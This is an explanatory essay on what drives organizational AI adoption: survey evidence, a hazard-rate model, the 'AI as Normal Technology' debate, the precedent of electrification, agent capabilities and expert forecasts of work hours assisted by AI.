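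A forecast of the total can also be accurate when many individual firms' plans are wrong. If 4 firms in 100 plan to adopt and don't, and 4 others adopt without having planned to, the total is exactly right but the forecasts for eight firms are wrong. The Census Bureau could measure how often this happens, because it sends each business four or five surveys over a year. It could also test whether large firms carry out their plans more often than small ones. If they do, forecasters should combine plans with traits.

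### Changes that reach everyone at once

British firms' plans in spring 2025 were a very poor predictor of AI adoption over the next year. Technopolis, one of the two firms that ran the government's first survey that spring, reports that 16% of businesses used AI and another 5% planned to in the near future. If all of those had followed through and no business had stopped, the rate would have reached 21%. A year later it was 32%, according to Ingham. So at least 11 in every 100 businesses had started using AI after saying they neither used it nor planned to, or about one in seven of those that gave that answer.

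Among businesses of all sizes that weren't using AI in early 2025, 19% had started a year later. About as many businesses took up AI in that year as in all the years before it. Stable traits can't explain this jump, because few businesses doubled in size or hired a team of engineers within the year. Something must have changed for most of them at once, such as better products, lower prices or more familiarity with AI. Large businesses did adopt faster, with about 25% of non-users starting in the same period.

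The doubling may overstate how much adoption grew. The Next Web (2026) reports that the adoption rate in another official survey, by the Office for National Statistics, almost tripled between late 2023 and June 2026. That is growth of about 50% a year, which is still fast but half the rate in the government survey. Some businesses in the government survey may also have been using software that contained AI in 2025 and only later recognized it as AI. That would be another change common to all firms, but in their reporting rather than their use of AI.

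ChatGPT Enterprise records give cleaner evidence of a change shared across organizations, though in depth of use rather than adoption. Chatterji and colleagues grouped customers by the quarter in which they adopted, and found that growth in use sped up in all the groups together in early 2026. If use grew only because organizations gained experience, each group should have sped up at a similar point after joining, so the 2024 customers before the 2025 customers. The researchers conclude that something affected customers broadly. The spread of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, doesn't seem to have been the cause, because most of the growth came from other use.

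However, they measured use by how much text and code the system produced. A new model that wrote longer answers would raise that figure for every customer on the same day, even if nobody asked more questions. The timing therefore shows that a shared change happened, but not how much of it was new work.

Payment data from small US businesses show a similar pattern in adoption itself, with firms founded in different years all reaching 10% at about the same time. A forecaster who watched the firms founded in 2019 for their first four years would have seen very little adoption, and no information about those firms would have revealed that most of the rise was still to come.

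The US survey (BTOS) supports the same conclusion. Its average hazard rate rose, whereas in the two-group example the rate falls as the fast adopters leave the pool. After subtracting firms that stopped using AI, about 3% of non-adopters started between mid-November 2025 and mid-April 2026, and about 6% did in the following five and a half months. High-capacity firms were presumably still adopting first, but AI became attractive to the others quickly enough to raise the average anyway.

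### Order and date

A simple model can combine traits with common changes. Give each organization a fixed score *r* for its traits and let *c* stand for everything that affects all organizations, such as the quality and price of AI products. Its hazard rate at any time is then

*h* = *r* × *c*.

If *c* doubles, every hazard rate doubles, and the two-group forecast for year ten comes true in year five. But the order of adoption doesn't change. The chance that organization A adopts before organization B is

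*r*ᴬ / (*r*ᴬ + *r*ᴮ),

and *c* has dropped out. With hazard rates of 0.20 and 0.05, a high-capacity firm adopts before a randomly chosen other firm 80% of the time, whether AI improves quickly or slowly.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how well real traits predict which of two firms adopts AI first. In the OECD figures for 2023 to 2025, large firms' hazard rate was about three times that of small firms, so the large firm should adopt first in about three out of four pairs. Management quality is a much weaker predictor. In the British survey, a management score 0.1 higher went with roughly 20% higher odds of using AI, and a 20% higher hazard rate would put the better-managed firm first in only 55% of pairs.

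The order can change if a common improvement helps some organizations more than others. For example, a cheap tool that needs no setup helps a café more than a bank with its own engineers. Something like this may have happened in Britain, where large businesses' lead in the odds of using AI narrowed in the year adoption doubled, though they were still ahead at the end of it. In the United States, firms with at least 250 employees had the highest rate under both the old and the new question, and were still first in October 2026.

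Dates are far less certain. If American businesses that don't yet use AI kept adopting it at the pace of mid-November 2025 to mid-April 2026, half of all businesses would use it by the middle of 2032. At the pace of mid-April to early October, half would use it in late 2029. The two dates are two and a half years apart, even though both come from the same survey question and large firms led throughout.

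## Will these traits still matter as AI becomes more capable?

Better AI could speed up adoption in every organization without changing which ones adopt first. It could also change how much the traits matter, since engineers are less of an advantage if AI can do their work. Technical staff and spare money will probably matter less as AI improves. The power to reorganize work, legal responsibility and the ability to check AI's output will probably matter for longer.

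### The case for slow uptake

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument that organizations will limit AI's effects however capable it becomes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that transformative economic effects will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.

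They separate the invention of new AI methods from innovation (turning methods into products) and from the adoption of those products. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the last part in two and give a speed limit for each stage:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
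| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

Early adoption is roughly what surveys count as adoption, and adaptation is roughly the redesign of work. Although a company can release a better model in a day, an insurer still has to decide who is responsible for the claims it handles.

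In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can maintain and take responsibility for. He estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly and nothing else changed, a 12-week project would still take eight weeks.

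### Why factories took 40 years to electrify

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, provides the main historical precedent, the slow adoption of electricity. History News Network recounts that electric light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories at that point, and reached about half in the early 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations opened.

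The delay came largely from the way steam had shaped factories. In *On the Dynamo and Email*, Newport describes how one huge steam engine turned overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners put machines on several floors around the engine to keep the shafts short. Many first used electricity by replacing the engine with one large motor and keeping the shafts, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

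The larger gain came from putting a small motor on each machine. Owners could then build single-story factories, arrange machines in the order the work required, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates this change to 1880–1930 and concludes that getting more output from the same labor and capital mattered more than saving energy. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 2003) describes a "productivity pause" of about three decades before the benefits arrived. In the 1920s, manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year.

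David found that electric power spread first in industries that were growing fast and building new plants anyway, while owners of sound steam-powered mills had good reason to keep using them, even if they knew about electricity. Similarly, American utilities later adopted new generating units when they needed another one.

Steam power was also slow to raise productivity in Britain. Nicholas Crafts, an economic historian cited by the IMF (2025), found that the gains came only after 1830, partly because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of the economy.

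But a long delay doesn't guarantee a large gain. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good example of a delayed gain, but notes that the productivity boom from information technology faded disappointingly early. The comparison with electrification may also exaggerate how long AI will take. Redesigning a company's billing is painful because it means giving up software, contracts and some jobs, but it seldom requires tearing down a building.

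### Access is not use

In a 2025 follow-up on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep improving rapidly. Their forecast doesn't depend on AI hitting a technical limit, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change a reader's mind about their argument.

They also distinguish deployment (making a new model available, which now takes almost no time) from diffusion, which depends on how much people use the model and for what. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of its users chose one on a given day.

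That example also shows how a supplier can remove a barrier. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it made ChatGPT choose between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. A product change like this can make expertise less important for starting to use AI, but organizations still have to do any restructuring themselves, such as reorganizing a claims department.

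Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, reports that Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark sees a 60% chance of this by 2028.

Narayanan argued in his keynote that even self-improving AI would not transform the economy at once, because a laboratory can't remove the remaining barriers. These include connecting AI to existing systems, making professionals' unwritten knowledge available to it, and changing regulations. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan repeated in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that human and organizational change will limit the pace more than capability does. They don't treat slow uptake as a reason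 to leave institutions alone, because they think institutions need serious reform.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make it continuous with earlier technologies. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, and the forecasts differ mainly on whether AI can redesign an office in that way.

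### Can agents do the integration work?

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. If they can connect software, clean up records and test the result, an organization needs fewer engineers to redesign its work. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that there is no reason why AI couldn't do any particular thing a person can, including managing other AIs. On this view, AI could also do the work of integrating AI into an organization.

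Agents have improved at work that someone else has specified. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

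In a freelance project, the client has already decided what to order, written a brief and supplied the files. Such projects also rarely require knowledge of how a particular organization works. The score is therefore good evidence that agents can replace much of the technical labor an organization might otherwise hire, but weaker evidence that they could work out the details of one organization, such as why an insurer's claims department uses three codes for the same injury.

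Reliability also matters. Narayanan explained in his keynote that an agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at 70% of tasks and always fail at the rest, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company could automate 70% of its invoices with the first agent, but it would have to check every invoice the second one handled. His team compared models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Those models came out before Fable 5.2, so the gap may have narrowed since.

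Researchers could test whether agents are replacing in-house experts by comparing how often firms with and without engineers rebuild a whole process. If agents are replacing experts, the gap should shrink as agents improve, and firms without engineers should be able to keep the new process running.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring how employees work, classed 2% of the workforce it tracks as having integrated AI into their workflow in the second quarter. Their number had grown by 36% in three months, from 1,739 to 2,369. But the figures cover only workers at ActivTrak's customers and don't show whether agents did the integration.

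Kapoor and colleagues also tested agents on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Redesigning an office is easier than original research in some ways, but it also starts without a precise brief. AI tools and technical classes alone didn't solve the startups' mapping problem, which suggests the same difficulty.

### Can AI teach its users?

A chatbot can explain a new method to employees at any hour, in terms of their own jobs. In Cohen and Levinthal's model, this would raise the share of outside knowledge that a less expert firm can absorb. Suppose AI raises firm A's share from 0.1 to 0.4 and firm B's from 0.5 to 0.6. With 100 units of outside knowledge, A now has 50 units of useful knowledge (10 of its own plus 40 absorbed) and B has 80 (20 plus 60), so B's lead falls from 50 units to 30.

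If this is happening, people in similar jobs should become more alike in how they use AI, and earlier training should matter less each year. In the American worker survey by Bick and colleagues, some people still use AI for many more tasks than others who do similar work, and measures of what AI could help with account for only about half of the variation in use. Nearly all of these workers have had access for years to chatbots that can explain their own uses. But a comparison at one moment can't show whether the differences are shrinking.

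The differences may arise partly because people have to think of a question before AI can answer it. A bookkeeper who believes that AI only writes emails won't ask how it could match payments to invoices. Learning also takes time. Narayanan, who studies AI for a living, says he spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and trying new ways of working with it. Few employers give their staff that much time, so spare staff time could remain an advantage even when the teaching costs nothing.

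AI can also weaken the expertise it seems to supply. Narayanan describes a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they haven't mastered and then lose what skill they had. A law firm whose trainees never learn to read a contract without AI may produce more for several years and then have nobody who can spot a bad clause. The firm could check for this by occasionally asking trainees to review a contract with known errors.

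### Will new firms displace slow ones?

AI can spread even if older firms don't change, because new firms built around it could take their customers. Startups built around AI already employ fewer people than comparable startups. If they can also charge less, an established company's old software and long chain of approvals would slow its own adoption but wouldn't stop its customers from leaving.

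Even much better entrants take time to displace incumbents. Suppose AI-based firms hold 1% of a market, and the ratio of their share to everyone else's grows by half each year. They would reach 50% after just over 11 years, or just under seven if the ratio doubled each year. During most of that time, the average firm's AI use would still depend heavily on the incumbents.

Signs of displacement would include young AI-based firms gaining market share and more older firms closing, mainly in industries where AI is most useful. Comparisons among startups can't show this because they leave out the older firms. National totals can't show it either, because output that moves from one firm to another leaves the total unchanged. Displacement is plausible, but the evidence described so far doesn't establish that it has begun on a large scale.

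Competition from startups will also vary by industry. A new software company needs little besides staff and computing, while a new hospital needs a building, licenses and patients who trust it, and no startup can replace a county court. Some entrants will sell to incumbents instead of competing with them, as FazeShift does when it collects payment on other companies' invoices. Incumbents that buy such services may keep their customers without building much expertise.

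### Can a few organizations have large effects?

A technology can matter a great deal even if most organizations don't use it. Suppose 1% of firms employ half of all workers, and those workers use AI for 40% of their hours. If no other firm uses AI, the firm-weighted adoption rate is 1%, but workers use AI for 20% of all working hours.

American employment is concentrated enough to make this possible, but large companies would have to use AI intensively. In Chatterji and colleagues' data, they use ChatGPT less per employee than smaller companies do.

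In science, a few organizations have already had very large effects. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with help from the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Every mathematician can use the result, whether or not their university has adopted AI.

A few companies will find it harder to change the economy by themselves when the benefits of their work depend on many other organizations. One company could discover a drug with AI, but testing the drug can require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, by Narayanan's estimate. Hospitals then have to prescribe it. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American GDP growth was still average and unemployment was below 5%, so no small group of companies had visibly transformed the economy by then. Effects could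 still be building in research budgets and unfinished products, and these would appear in GDP figures only later.

### Which traits should fade and which should last?

Agents reduce some delays much more than others. Suppose two insurers want to redesign claims handling. The first has engineers but needs approval from many managers. The second has no engineers, but its head of claims can change the process without anyone else's approval.

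| Step | First insurer, before agents | Second insurer, before agents | First insurer, with agents | Second insurer, with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 4 months | 10 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| Finding out how staff handle claims | 3 months | 3 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Approvals and reorganization | 8 months | 2 months | 8 months | 2 months |
| Total | 15 months | 15 months | 11 months | 6 months |

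Before AI agents, the two insurers would have finished at the same time, but now the second finishes five months earlier. A forecaster who still ranked them by their number of engineers would get the order wrong. Getting authority to redesign work now accounts for a larger share of the delay, although having that authority is no more useful than before.

Spare money should also matter less for starting to use AI, because useful tools already cost little. It could matter more for the heaviest uses, because running thousands of agents all day may be expensive. A company with little spare money might have to ration them even if it knows what to do with them.

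The value of being able to check AI's output is likely to rise and then fall for ordinary work. Suppose a human freelancer charges $600 for a design, an agent attempts it for $20, and the company hires the freelancer if the agent fails. If *p* is the agent's chance of success, trying the agent first saves money when

cost of checking < 600*p* − 20.

This example assumes the freelancer's work needs no checking. If the agent has a 2.5% chance of success, it isn't worth trying even if checking is free. At 41.3%, it is worth trying if checking costs less than about $228. A company with a designer who can judge the result for $50 should try it, but one that must pay an outside reviewer $300 should not. At 90%, the limit rises to $520 and both should try it. Expertise in judging work therefore makes the most difference between the two companies while AI is good but still often wrong.

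Checking should stay important for longer where mistakes are serious. Narayanan argues that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes tasks, and running without human supervision. A hospital using a general-purpose agent to help with diagnoses would therefore need clinicians to supervise it. A more reliable agent would need less supervision, but the hospital would still want evidence that it was more reliable, and producing that evidence takes people who understand the work.

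Legal responsibility changes even more slowly, because better AI performance doesn't by itself alter the law. A bank may have to explain why it refused a loan whether a person or an AI made the decision. The law can also make adoption easier. If regulators accept a common test for a product, each bank has less to prove on its own, which helps small banks without lawyers most.

Usable data may become less of an advantage where the problem is messy records, since AI agents could match entries for the same customer under different names in ten spreadsheets. It should remain an advantage where nobody has written the information down. To get around this, theahura suggests paying people to be recorded while they work and training AI on the recordings. An organization would still need its staff to agree, and workers who fear for their jobs have reason to refuse.

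Managers will also have to specify what they want. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), Narayanan predicts that AI will do any task people can specify precisely enough, leaving people the rest, including deciding what to do next. If that is right, targets and performance records could become more useful to an organization than another programmer. The British management survey found a link of this kind, but that was in 2023, before capable agents existed.

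### What do forecasters expect?

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030. Their panel of 339 includes computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. The experts' median forecast was 18%, compared with the public's 10%. The median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would reach at least 9%.

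According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the measured share rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, or by about a third per year. If that growth rate continues, the share will reach nearly 20% by mid-2030. If the share instead rises by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach only about 12%. The experts' forecast is therefore close to the 20% figure, which assumes compound growth.

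These levels are rough. Survey answers put the 2024 share between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Experts on the panel saw an earlier estimate of 2%, so some might have forecast a higher share if they had known the newer figure. The trend is probably more reliable than the level, as long as people keep interpreting the questions the same way.

Adoption also looks much smaller when measured in hours than in users. In the same survey, 39.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* cites Census Bureau data showing that about 55% of workers use AI on the job. Dividing 6.3% by 39.2% suggests that AI assists about 16% of a weekly user's hours, or six and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

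Reaching 18% of hours would require deeper use, because even if every worker used AI each week at the present depth, it would assist only about 16%. Most growth since 2024 has come from new users, and the supply of new users will eventually run out. The traits that affect depth, such as authority to redesign work, should therefore matter more to this forecast toward the end of the decade.

The experts were too cautious about AI's abilities. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, 14 years before that deadline, while the share of assisted hours was still in single digits. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that capability and use move at different speeds. It doesn't show that use will stay slow, because organizations have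 had little time to use AI this capable.

Economists also expect a gap between AI's capability and its effects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a rapid-progress scenario for 2030. In that scenario, AI outperforms people at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial work faster than humans.

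| Economists' median forecast | Rapid scenario |
|---|---|
| GDP growth by 2050 | 3.5% a year (2.5% without assuming rapid progress) |
| Labor force participation in 2030 | 59.1% (62.6% in 2025) |
| Labor force participation in 2050 | 55% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth in 2030 | 75% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth in 2050 | 80% |

An extra percentage point of growth would make American output 25% larger in 2050, at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion, though it may seem small for an economy with machines that can do nearly everything. The economists were very unsure, with 80% ranges for annual growth in 2050 running from 1% to 7%. Some explained their forecasts with uneven and delayed diffusion, including the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity. Others cited shortages of energy and chips, or an aging population.

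Both surveys forecast national totals, without separate figures for large and small firms, regions or public bodies. The economists who mentioned uneven diffusion considered differences between organizations informally but did not model them. A forecaster who wants to use what is known about organizational traits has to divide the total into groups, as the earlier forecast did with high-capacity firms and others.

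The effects of AI can depend on how its use is divided among organizations, even if the total is the same. The experts' median forecast of 18% of work hours assisted by AI could come true if every organization used AI for 18% of its work. It could also come true if organizations employing a fifth of workers used AI for 70% of their hours and all others used it for 5%. The second case would probably produce larger gaps in productivity and more displacement.

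### Uneven uptake across firms, regions and public services

Better products make it easier for any firm to start using AI, so firms could come to differ less in whether they adopt it. But they could differ more in how extensively they use it, because firms that can reorganize quickly gain more from each improvement.

Cheap AI agents should reduce the disadvantage of regions far from consultants and engineers. Some regional differences would remain because jobs differ between regions. Poleg compared American industries using the same worker survey and concluded that reported time savings depend on how much of a job already consists of handling information. A city of insurers would therefore save more time than a farming town, even if employers in both were equally willing and able to use AI. Better robots could change this, but employers would have to buy and install them, so spare money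 would matter more.

Public services are more likely than firms to face lasting delays, because they often can't change a process without changing a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology even though the problems this causes are obvious to everyone.

A public body that is slow to adopt AI can also get more work because others have adopted it. Narayanan notes that AI has made filing lawsuits much easier. Suppose a benefits office can decide 1,000 appeals a month, and AI-written appeals raise the number it receives from 1,000 to 1,300. After a year it has a backlog of 3,600 appeals, or 3.6 months of work. The office may then have no spare staff time to test AI, even though it now needs AI more.

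Kapoor and colleagues argue that identifying such a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis. In medicine, for example, they ask whether computer simulation could replace some drug testing, and how regulators would have to change. At the benefits office, likewise, better AI would do little to shorten the queue if every appeal still needed three signatures. A rule that let one trained official approve simple cases could shorten it even before the office bought anything.
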